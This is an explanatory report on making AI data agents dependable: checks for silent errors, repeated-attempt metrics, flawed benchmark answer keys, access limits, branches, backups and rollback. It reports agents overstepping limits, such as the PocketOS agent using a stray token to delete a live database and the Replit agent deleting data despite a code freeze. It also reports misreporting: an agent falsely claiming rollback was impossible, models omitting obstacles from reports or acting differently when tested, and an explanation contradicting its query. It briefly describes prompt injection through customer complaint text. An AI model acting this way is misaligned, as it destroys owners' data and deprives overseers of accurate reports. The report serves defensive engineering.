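| What the model got | Programs that ran | Correct answers | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
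|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 71 | 25 | 65% |
| A description of the data as well | 69 | 46 | 33% |
| The description, and up to two retries with error messages | 90 | 69 | 23% |
| The description, and up to two retries without error messages | 87 | 69 | 21% |

Showing the model its error messages got three more programs to run but produced no more correct answers than asking again without them. The model retried only when a program failed to run or printed its output in the wrong form, so a program that ran and returned a wrong number in the right form was never retried. Necula had switched off the model's extended reasoning. A current agent would probably improve on the rate of one wrong answer in five, but it still wouldn't get an error message for using the wrong filter.

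### Rules about rows and values

The easiest checks to run are rules that a correct result must satisfy. For example, a churn rate must lie between 0% and 100%, and a customer number shouldn't appear twice in the customer table. Ordinary software can apply such rules after every step. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent misread three files of hourly magnetic measurements because they had no header row, and joined them into a table 260 times too long. The join caused no error message, but one rule flagged it for making a table more than five times longer, another flagged a jump in blank values, and the agent's next attempt passed the checks.

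That fivefold limit would miss the faulty churn join, which turned 300 rows into 600, and the faulty revenue join, which added 10%. A stricter limit would raise false alarms, since some joins are supposed to add rows. The annual plan, for example, is meant to have twelve rows per order. A useful rule therefore has to specify what one row represents, and somebody has to update it when that changes.

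Very specific rules can be very good at catching the mistakes they describe. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) tested agents that build computer models of factories, and 30 of the models ran but gave wrong answers. In 15 of them, the agent had stopped two machines for the operator's break without stopping the operator, so the model counted the break as work. A rule that no operator should be busy while their machine is stopped caught all 15, with no false alarms. All the behavioural rules together caught 16 of the 30 and missed the cases where the agent had misread the specification.

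Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in data analysis. Their own harness, RADAR, compares each operation with what the agent has already found in the data. Suppose an agent filters a table for the country "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values and it contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the query and returns the list. If the agent has read only a sample of the column, the query goes ahead, because "United States" might appear further down. RADAR also rejects a join like the one that produced 25 rows, unless the agent confirms that the join should return every combination.

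Using the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR made 289 silent errors on 1,054 tasks and DS-STAR made 405. Part of the improvement came from better file exploration, but when Yan and colleagues turned off only the checks, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Among delivered answers, mistakes in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while mistakes in choosing the source or scope, such as using the wrong set of records, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. For example, a count of active customers that wrongly includes free trials has valid rows and a plausible total, so it breaks no rule unless the company has written one about free trials.

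A company also has to confirm that its checks ran. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring coverage, the share of required checks that ran before their deadline. It recommends a separate figure for each type of requirement, because a thousand easy row counts could otherwise hide one missing check on refunds. But coverage counts a worthless check the same as a good one, so a high figure doesn't prove that the results are correct.

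### Comparing the result with another figure

Reconciliation means comparing a result with a figure the company already trusts. If the bank received $20,000 from subscribers in March and the revenue table shows $22,000, something is wrong. This is a strong check because the bank's figure doesn't depend on anything the agent did.

A total can match even when its breakdown is wrong. If a join assigns some Spanish payments to Portugal, total March revenue is still $20,000, but both countries' figures are wrong. Correct figures can also differ. In April, customers pay $12,000 for annual plans, but finance counts only $1,000 as that month's revenue, so the check should pass only if the two figures differ by $11,000. A new question may have no trusted figure to check against.

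An agent can check a number by calculating it a second way. For example, it can get March churn from the cancellation records, then compare the list of paying customers on 1 March with the list on 31 March. If a faulty join makes the first method return 600 and the lists give 300, the mismatch reveals an error. Rerunning the first query would only return 600 again. InfoQ's *AI Changes the Data Interface, Not the Query Engine* describes a setup in which an agent writes the query, the database program DuckDB computes the figures, and the agent interprets them. Anyone can then rerun the analysis and get the same figures, which would show whether the agent misquoted one but would also repeat any mistake in the query.

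Even two different routes can agree on a wrong number if they share an assumption, such as counting free trials as customers. Asking the same agent to start again doesn't reliably help either. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents tried to fix software bugs five times each, and when a model silently failed, its five wrong fixes were nearly identical. GPT-5 and Llama 4 also shared many of their silent failures, with both failing on about half of the tasks that defeated either one. But 16 tasks misled only one of the four models tested, so a different model would have offered some protection there.

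### A second model as judge

A language model can review another model's work, and the review is more informative if the reviewer can query the data. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a reviewer called SAR-Agent, built on OpenAI's 2025 model o3. SAR-Agent checks a SQL query by running up to 30 rounds of small test queries, each aimed at one possible fault. It might test whether a join duplicates rows, or whether a column marked as useless separates schools from school districts.

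Jin and Zhu ran SAR-Agent on the reference queries of two benchmarks and had SQL experts check the items it flagged. The experts confirmed 83% of them on one benchmark and 89% on the other. These figures measure its precision and don't account for the faults it missed. An earlier group of experts had listed 161 faulty items on the first benchmark, and SAR-Agent missed 23 of them, a good result for a model of that age.

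On the second benchmark, SAR-Agent had access only to the tables in the reference query. A reviewer with that restriction can detect a bad join but can't discover that a better table exists. It also can't determine which definition of "active customer" the finance team approved unless someone provides it. If about one flag in six is a false alarm, an agent that acts on every flag will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

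### When attempts agree

Another common check is to run the agent several times and accept the most frequent answer. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, at least three of five will be right about 84% of the time. The gain shrinks when the attempts tend to make the same mistakes.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) organised the KDD Cup's 2026 contest on data agents and, in *A Design Space for Data Agents*, examined the code of the ten highest-ranked entries. All ten converted documents and videos into structured data before computing an answer, and seven then checked the content or coverage of what they had extracted. When assembling tables from documents, for example, the winner checked row counts and whether every entity was present. Nine limited how many times the agent could try to repair a failure. Seven kept provenance, a record of which sources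 and steps produced a result.

Only three entries included a separate specification of the required output. This is surprising because unwanted or missing columns caused nearly half of the failures examined when Grok 4.5 was tested on the same benchmark. The runner-up didn't check its extracted content, so an entry could do very well without that step. Li and colleagues compared finished entries without switching the checks on and off, so they couldn't determine how much any check contributed.

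The runner-up relied more on agreement between attempts. By default, its scheduler aimed for four matching answers, with a limit of ten attempts. To save time, the attempts reused the same tables extracted from documents, so they also shared any extraction mistakes. If the software misreads 300 cancellations as 800 in a scanned report, every attempt will calculate with 800 and they will probably agree. If such mistakes make the answer wrong in one task out of five, more attempts cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

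The winning entry voted on which tables to use. In 33 tasks, Li and colleagues could compare its choices with the tables used in model-written solutions. It selected a median of 6.25% of the candidate tables and included, on average, 89% of the tables in the solutions. In five tasks it omitted one of the solution's tables, and in two of those the omitted table received no votes in five rounds. Because a language model also wrote the solutions, another table may sometimes have worked equally well. Still, the agent can easily make the same omission in all five rounds, so a unanimous vote can be wrong. The software reduced this risk by keeping unselected tables available for later steps.

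Agreement between answers deserves little weight when provenance shows that they came from the same extracted table. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent then return to the original document before generating more answers. They also propose planting known errors in extracted tables to test whether agents can find and fix them. A company could run the same test on a copy of its own data warehouse.

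### Counting repeated success

Repeated attempts can also measure how dependable an agent is. While pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, pass^k requires all k to succeed. If c of n attempts at a task are correct, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. If three of five attempts are correct, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Only one pair contains both failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. An analyst who can recognise the better of two answers would be satisfied 90% of the time. A company that sends out the report on Monday and again on Tuesday without looking would get both right 30% of the time.

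*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time with one attempt but succeeded in all eight attempts only 25% of the time. GPT-4o is long out of date, but pass^k is still calculated the same way.

The formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, testers must reset the database each time. Otherwise, an agent that deletes duplicate customers on its first attempt makes the second attempt easier. Testers also need to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does with 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each. If one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others,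 while another has a 50% chance on every task, both average 50% accuracy, but pass^2 is 50% for the first and 25% for the second. The company could safely give the first agent the half it always solves, if the company knew which tasks those were.

### Small errors over many steps

A long analysis has many steps at which a silent error can enter. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is

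0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

If checks catch and repair nine errors out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance rises to

0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

Neither figure is a forecast, because both assume independence, which is a strong assumption and is false across repeated attempts. On Snowflake's data-engineering benchmark in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 in the CoCo harness solved 73.8% of tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have solved about 40% of tasks three times in a row. It actually solved 64.1% three times in a row, which means that its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

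Errors within one analysis probably cluster too, which can make the outcome better than the simple formula gives. Suppose each step is 99.9% reliable in 90% of tasks but only 90.9% reliable in the other 10%. The average step is still 99% reliable, but the chance of completing 50 steps correctly is about 86% instead of 61%, because most of the errors fall in tasks that would have failed anyway. Shared components can make the outcome worse, because one wrong table at the second step can spoil the next 48, even if the agent carries them out perfectly.

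Checks also catch some kinds of errors better than others. Suppose half of the errors are bad joins and half are wrong definitions, and the checks catch 90% of the bad joins but none of the wrong definitions. The checks then catch 45% of errors overall, and the chance that all 50 steps are correct is 76%. A company that tested its checks only on bad joins would have expected a 95% chance.

### Reliability and average accuracy

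Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reliability needs its own measures, as it has in aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure causes. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model did every task five times on the GAIA benchmark, which tests general research with tools, and on a corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

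If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, their score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 for an agent that solves a task in all five attempts or in none of them, but only 0.04 for an agent that succeeds in three. Constant failure gets a high score because a company can plan around a task that the agent never gets right much more easily than one that worked in testing and then fails in routine use.

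Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more between runs. Agents usually coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of their data, but they were more sensitive to rewording. Paraphrased instructions lowered some models' accuracy much more than others', which matters for a data agent because managers won't all phrase a question the same way.

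These results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and neither benchmark involves a large data warehouse. The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. A company would therefore learn more from repeating twenty of its own questions five times each than from a published ranking.

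### Declining to answer

An agent that makes mistakes could still work without review if it declined questions it was likely to get wrong, a practice called abstention. The agent gives each answer a confidence score, and the harness releases only answers that score above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the agent answers.

Suppose an agent would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered all of them. With a threshold, it answers 60 and gets 57 right. The error rate among its answers falls from 20% to 5%, but coverage falls from 100% to 60%. People have to handle the other 40 questions, including 23 the agent would have answered correctly. A higher threshold would probably remove more errors but leave more work for people.

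None of this helps unless confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that is 80% confident in every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its success rate. But because every answer has the same score, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Companies therefore can't assume that a model with realistic average confidence can pick out its own mistakes.

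Fixed rules have sometimes been better than a model's own judgement at deciding when not to answer a database question. When the semantic layer in dbt Labs' comparison failed, it usually refused to answer, which requires no confidence score. Claude Opus 4.8, left to decide for itself, often answered ambiguous questions too soon.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related ability, stopping when the data turn out to be unfit for the analysis. Its 97 tasks are based on industrial quality control. In some, the agent must first check a measuring instrument, which must account for no more than 30% of the variation in a study and distinguish at least five categories. If the instrument fails, any analysis of its readings is worthless, even if the arithmetic is correct. Forty such decision points come in two versions, one where the agent should continue and one where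 it should stop, so an agent that always stopped would do no better than one that never did.

In October 2026, 13 models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 272 of the latter cases, the agent had correctly reported the result that should have decided the choice, but it still chose wrongly in 201 of them. The churn agent makes the same mistake when it compares price plans despite the missing records.

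The measure behind the 19% is a little strict, because it counts any forbidden calculation as a mistake even if the agent doesn't use the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% relied on invalid evidence (range 31% to 61%). That is still far too many if nobody reviews the reports.

Peng and colleagues then told the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task. The top-ranked agent's rate of correctly stopping rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correctly continuing fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of correctly stopping rose from 17% to 44%, and its rate of correctly continuing stayed at 81%. Claude Opus 5's rate of correctly stopping rose only from 17% to 25%. The instruction is easy to add, and a company should probably include it. But its effect varies so much between models that the company would also need to test it,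 using some questions that the agent should answer and some that it shouldn't.

### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark can't measure any of this properly if its own answers are wrong. Jin and Zhu audited two of the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, combining SAR-Agent with manual review by SQL experts. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 questions (62.8%) they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. The other 426 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow had no public reference query.

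The most common cause in both benchmarks was misunderstanding the data or schema. In four Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the reference query joined or unpacked tables without removing duplicates and so inflated the row count, the same silent error as in the churn example. Another query swapped longitude and latitude. In BIRD, some annotators took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten. The totals include ambiguous questions, so they overstate how many reference answers are simply wrong.

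To find out how this affected claimed accuracy, Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and tested 16 agents on the old and new versions. Twelve scored higher after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, largely because its correct queries had been marked wrong under the old answer key. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. Four agents scored lower, one partly because it had made the same counting mistake as the annotators. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

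These were mostly older systems. The researchers also revised each corrected answer until they and SAR-Agent agreed on it, which could favour agents that interpret questions as SAR-Agent does. They didn't rescore any agents on Spider 2.0-Snow. They audited its reference queries as they stood in August 2025, and the benchmark's developers updated those queries that October. The 62.8% error rate therefore may not apply to the scores above 90% that systems reached in 2026.

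Marking rules can also cause correct answers to be rejected, even when the reference values are right. In an earlier version of Necula's experiment, the instructions didn't specify how to label the entries in a ranking or write the units, and the scoring program rejected answers that had the correct figures. With retries and error messages, accuracy was 23.4 points lower than with clear instructions. A company that builds its own test has to audit the reference answers and the marking before it trusts the score. Otherwise, its developers may change a correct agent to match a mistake in the answer key.

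### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent can also work around a problem without reporting it. Suppose the churn agent can't open the March complaints file, uses February's instead, and writes that complaints explain most of the cancellations. A manager who doesn't know about the substitution has no reason to doubt the conclusion or ask for the right file.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the company's two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A newer model can therefore be worse at reporting problems even if it is better at the work. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

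OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Companies that run the same models in another harness would have to write and test their own instructions. Good test results also may not fully carry over to daily use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, according to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

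A model's explanation of its work can also contradict the work. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example in which trial accounts are excluded according to the explanation but included in the query. Someone who read only the explanation would think the agent had used finance's definition of an active customer.

The harness can prevent some of this without relying on the model to report problems. It runs every action, so it can record each file that failed to open and each query that returned an error, and add the list to the report. Software can also search the final SQL for the filter that should remove free trials. But a log of failed actions can't include a necessary file that the agent never tried to open.

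## Limiting access and undoing mistakes

Even good checks miss some errors, so a company that stops reviewing an agent's work also has to limit the harm a missed error can cause. That harm depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do. Querying the wrong customer table spoils one report, but deleting the table could stop the company from billing anyone.

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of automation as its benefits minus its costs, and points out that the benefits build up slowly while the cost of a deleted database arrives all at once. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a year and saves $30 on each, for a total of $30,000. If one task in 1,000 ends in a $50,000 mistake, the company loses $20,000 in an average year. Halving the error rate would leave it $5,000 ahead. Limiting the loss from any mistake to $500 would leave it $29,500 ahead,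 even at the original error rate.

| What the agent does | Example | Likely harm from a mistake | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Queries the payments table | A wrong figure | The data are unchanged, but people may have acted on the figure |
| Writes to a private copy | Tries a new revenue calculation | Wasted time and storage | Yes, by dropping the copy |
| Changes a shared table | Merges duplicate customers | Errors in every report that uses the table | Usually, if the old version still exists |
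| Deletes | Drops a table or a whole database | Lost records | Only from a copy that the deletion didn't reach |
| Sends data outside | Emails a customer list to a supplier | Disclosure | No |

Reading data can also expose private facts. In one of Ang and colleagues' examples, an agent asks for a department's total travel expenses and then for the same total without one employee. Each query returns only a total, but if the totals are $41,000 and $38,500, that employee claimed $2,500.

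### Permissions and spending limits

Software usually gets access to a database with a token, a long password that carries a set of permissions. The churn agent's token should let it read the tables it needs and write only to its scratch area. The token should also expire when the job ends, so that another agent that finds it in a file six months later can't use it.

Many databases also support row-level access rules, which add a condition to every query. An agent working for a manager in Singapore then gets only Singapore's customers, even if it requests all of them. These rules automatically apply to an agent that shares its user's permissions, as OpenAI's does. But if that user is a database administrator, the agent can also delete tables, so it is safer to give an unattended agent its own account with fewer permissions.

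Telling an agent not to delete anything protects data much less than withholding the permission to delete. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, cautions that agents will bypass a warning that stands between them and their goal. It describes a request to change one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at the live database. If the agent's account hadn't been able to delete tables, the wrong setting would have produced an error message instead.

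Using a second model as a guard also worked poorly when Ang and colleagues tried it. They asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether 13 queries broke a very simple rule, such as keeping an average quantity below 30. The models scored an F1 of only 0.4, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. The researchers instead built each rule into the query, so the database enforces it. For example, a tax agent can't record more than half of a restaurant bill as a business expense. This added almost no running time in five database systems. Newer models would probably make better guards, but a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

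An agent can also run up a large bill without changing any data. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. If a query over the full payment history costs $2 and an agent stuck in a loop runs it 5,000 times overnight, the company owes $10,000. A $100 spending limit would stop the agent after 50 queries. A limit on changed rows works the same way. If the company expects about 200 duplicate customers, the harness can stop any job that tries to remove more than 1,000.

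### Transactions and branches

A limit can stop an agent halfway through a change. For example, the agent might have deleted a duplicate customer record but not yet moved its payments to the record it is keeping, which leaves those payments without a customer. A transaction prevents this by grouping changes so that the database makes all of them or none. If the agent stops early, the database restores the deleted record.

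Transactions work best for changes that take seconds. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains that a database has to keep old versions of its data while a transaction is open, which interferes with its routine cleanup. A transaction also has no lasting name, so an agent can't leave one version, try another, and compare the two.

Lakehouses, which keep tables as files in cloud storage so that many programs can use them, usually guarantee all-or-nothing changes only for one table at a time. A pipeline that changes several tables can therefore fail partway and leave only some of them updated. In *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, Sheng, Montana and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that neither Snowflake nor Databricks offered a ready-made way to publish a whole pipeline's results together.

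A branch is a named, separate version of the data that an agent can change for as long as it needs. It shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences, so branching a table with a billion rows takes little extra storage at first. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) points out that without branches, an agent has to copy the whole database, reconcile a scratch table by hand, or keep its own list of changes so it can reverse them.

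A test copy has to be fully separate from the original files. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files while rebuilding a test copy. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), 614 folders in the copy were links to the originals, and the agent followed them while cleaning up. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been removed, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged.

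### One change from branch to rollback

Sheng and colleagues describe Bauplan, a lakehouse that creates a branch for every pipeline run. Several of them work for the company that sells it. The subscription company's annual-plan change, which spreads each $240 payment over twelve months, could go through such a system like this:

1. The agent starts a run, and the system creates a temporary branch from the live data. Managers keep seeing the existing tables.
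2. The agent rebuilds the core table on the branch, with twelve rows for each annual order.
3. The system runs the company's data tests. April revenue from the 50 annual orders is $1,000, as finance wanted. But marketing's table now counts 600 new annual orders instead of 50, so that test fails and the live tables stay as they were.
4. The agent changes marketing's query to count order numbers instead of rows. All the tests pass on the next run.
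5. The system merges the branch, publishing both tables at the same moment. No dashboard can combine the new core table with the old marketing table.
6. A week later, finance notices that refunded annual orders still count as revenue. An engineer restores both tables from the version saved before the merge.

The rollback restores the error the agent was supposed to fix, because the old tables count all $12,000 as April revenue. But finance at least understands this error, and the next pipeline run can add the week's new orders from the raw data.

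The merge could block only the errors that the tests caught, and nobody had written a test for refunds. The branch stopped the marketing error only because somebody had thought to check that order count.

Sheng and colleagues also found a flaw in the procedure using a small formal model written in Alloy, a language for searching a design for states that break its rules. A failed run leaves its branch open so that engineers can inspect it. Another agent could start from that branch, finish successfully and merge, bringing the first run's half-finished tables into the live data. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but then the system couldn't reuse the correct parts of a failed run. The researchers hadn't settled on a fix.

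Permission can also lapse between the test and the merge. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a prototype that addresses this for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Before accepting an agent's change, the database checks again that the data, supporting evidence, policy and authority behind it are still valid. If finance withdrew its approval of the annual-plan rule while the agent was testing it, a check of this kind should block the merge.

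### What rollback can't undo

Rolling back a live database is harder than rolling back a report table. If the agent had changed the billing database itself, returning it to last week's version would also erase a week of genuine orders. Someone would have to re-enter those orders, or skip the rollback and find and reverse only the agent's changes.

People may also have acted on the wrong figures. If the refund error made annual plans look more profitable, a manager may have spent more on advertising them, and restoring the table won't return the money. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that files an incorrect tax return. The company can correct its own accounts, but the tax office already has a legally binding document, so the company has to file an amendment and may face a penalty.

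Disclosure is worse, because there may be no useful correction. Once a supplier has received the customer list, the company can ask the supplier to delete it but can't be sure that nobody kept a copy. Actions outside the database therefore need controls that apply before the action happens. The harness could allow only approved recipients, or hold outgoing messages until the tests finish.

### Backups and documented losses

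A backup protects against deletion only if the agent can't delete it too. It is safest under a separate account, in a different place, with a token that the agent never sees. Even then, if the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the company loses 15 hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss by keeping a log of every change and replaying it up to the moment before the deletion. Restoring can also have side effects. On the cloud host Railway, restoring a backup removes any newer ones, according to the company's documentation.

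In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, but this was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change live data. Replit had not yet separated the development database from the live one. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation of the two databases. The agent's explanation of its behaviour is the most doubtful part of this account, since the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

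Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, lost the site's database in early 2026 while using Claude Code to move another site to Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude had advised against putting both sites on shared infrastructure, but Grigorev wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of two setups. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud systems. Terraform lists its planned changes before making them, and Grigorev let the agent run both steps without reading the list himself. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up real systems with ones that were safe to delete.

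The command removed two and a half years of records along with the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data in about a day. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, agrees with the press on the main facts. Claude deleted the database, but most of what went wrong was in how access and backups were set up. The agent had permission to destroy the whole setup, and it could delete every backup.

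The PocketOS case is more disputed. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with login details. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also had permission to delete data anywhere in the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database.

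The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026) in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*. Rental customers arrived on Saturday morning to find that the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payments, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

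Crane and Railway disagree about the safeguards. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could restrict a token to one project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create one gave it far too much access. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups. Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Even if that is true, a customer who can't see a backup and gets no clear answer for 30 hours can't count on it when planning a recovery.

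According to both accounts, Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Railway has since extended the delay to the programming interface, but this still doesn't protect individual tables. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a different customer who had lost tables inside a database asked for the same rescue and was told that these were "two very different scenarios".

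News coverage emphasized the agent's written "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. A model writes such a text afterward, when asked, so it isn't good evidence of why the agent acted. It does suggest that the agent's instructions included the rules and that they didn't stop it.

It isn't clear how common these losses are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely. Cyera also sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

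### Text that misleads an agent

Text that an agent reads can also cause it to delete data. Databases hold a lot of text written by strangers, such as complaints, reviews and delivery notes. A language model receives that text in the same stream as its real instructions and doesn't always distinguish between them. A complaint that contains a command could change what the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

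Access limits can contain the harm even if an agent is misled. An agent with read-only access can't delete the customer table. Row-level rules can stop it from reading the records of customers outside its user's region, and if it can't send anything outside the company, it can't leak the records it does read. The most dangerous agent is one that reads strangers' text, has access to private records and can send messages. The subscription company could split that work between two agents. One would sort complaints into simple categories and have no other access, and the other would use those categories without reading the complaints.

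A misleading complaint could still cause the first agent to file it under the wrong category. Branches protect the live tables until the merge, but an agent on a branch can still send data outside unless the harness prevents it. Ang and colleagues want rules to follow data from the database through programs, files and messages, so that private records remain private wherever the agent takes them. They have built this for queries inside a database, but tracking information after an agent has summarised it in its own words remains a research goal.

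### Databases designed for agents

In a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues report that on Neon, a database service with branches, agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. They propose a new kind of database for agents and support the proposal with two small studies, both using models that are now old.

The first study used the BIRD benchmark and two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Giving the models more attempts raised success rates by 14% to 70%. The attempts overlapped heavily, and often less than 10–20% of the pieces of work were distinct, so a database could avoid repeating work by sharing results between attempts. In the second study, OpenAI's o3 tried 22 tasks that each involved two databases. Hints about where to find the data reduced the average number of queries from 12.67 to 10.38.

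The rest of the paper proposes a design in which an agent would send the database its goal along with its query. The database could then return a rough answer during early exploration, suggest better tables or warn about cost. The database would also keep a shared memory of what earlier agents had learned. Liu and colleagues recognise that this memory could leak information between users with different permissions, but they do not offer a solution.

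Branching has been tested more thoroughly. In April 2026 Ang, Durand and colleagues tested six database setups on five kinds of agent work, from software development to simulations with 1,000 simultaneous workers. No setup completed all five within the two-hour limit. Dolt completed three and created branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon read data quickly but was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them.

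By September, *Git4Data* (2026) reported that 1,000 agents could each branch a database with negligible overhead per branch, and that the agents' own queries had become the bottleneck. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, and they ran one search task with five agents for 20 steps each, while the original test used ten agents for 100 steps. The subscription company would need only one or two branches to test a change to its revenue table.

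An agent's work also extends beyond the database. If it loads a table into Python and then switches to another branch of the database, Python may still hold the old version. Ang, Huang and colleagues built Checkpoint-lite, a tool that saves the state of the programs and files as well. In early tests, it saved one gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing method. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes extending transaction guarantees to groups of agents, and suggests training a language model to choose how strictly to separate them. This might improve speed, but if the model chose too loose a setting, it would weaken the safeguard without anyone noticing.

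The "agentic lakehouse" papers are about Bauplan, and people at Bauplan Labs wrote most of them. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, argue that infrastructure rather than intelligence now limits trustworthy data engineering. Bauplan is in use, and Sheng and colleagues say that people and coding assistants have created millions of branches on it, but there is much less evidence about agents.

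Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, broke a pipeline on purpose by giving it incompatible versions of two software packages, then asked agents to repair it. Each agent worked on a branch, and a fixed program had to approve the result before it could be merged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the logs, test branches and package settings as intended. Some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed, but none disrupted the lakehouse. Tagliabue and Greco call this a demonstration of feasibility and give no success rates.

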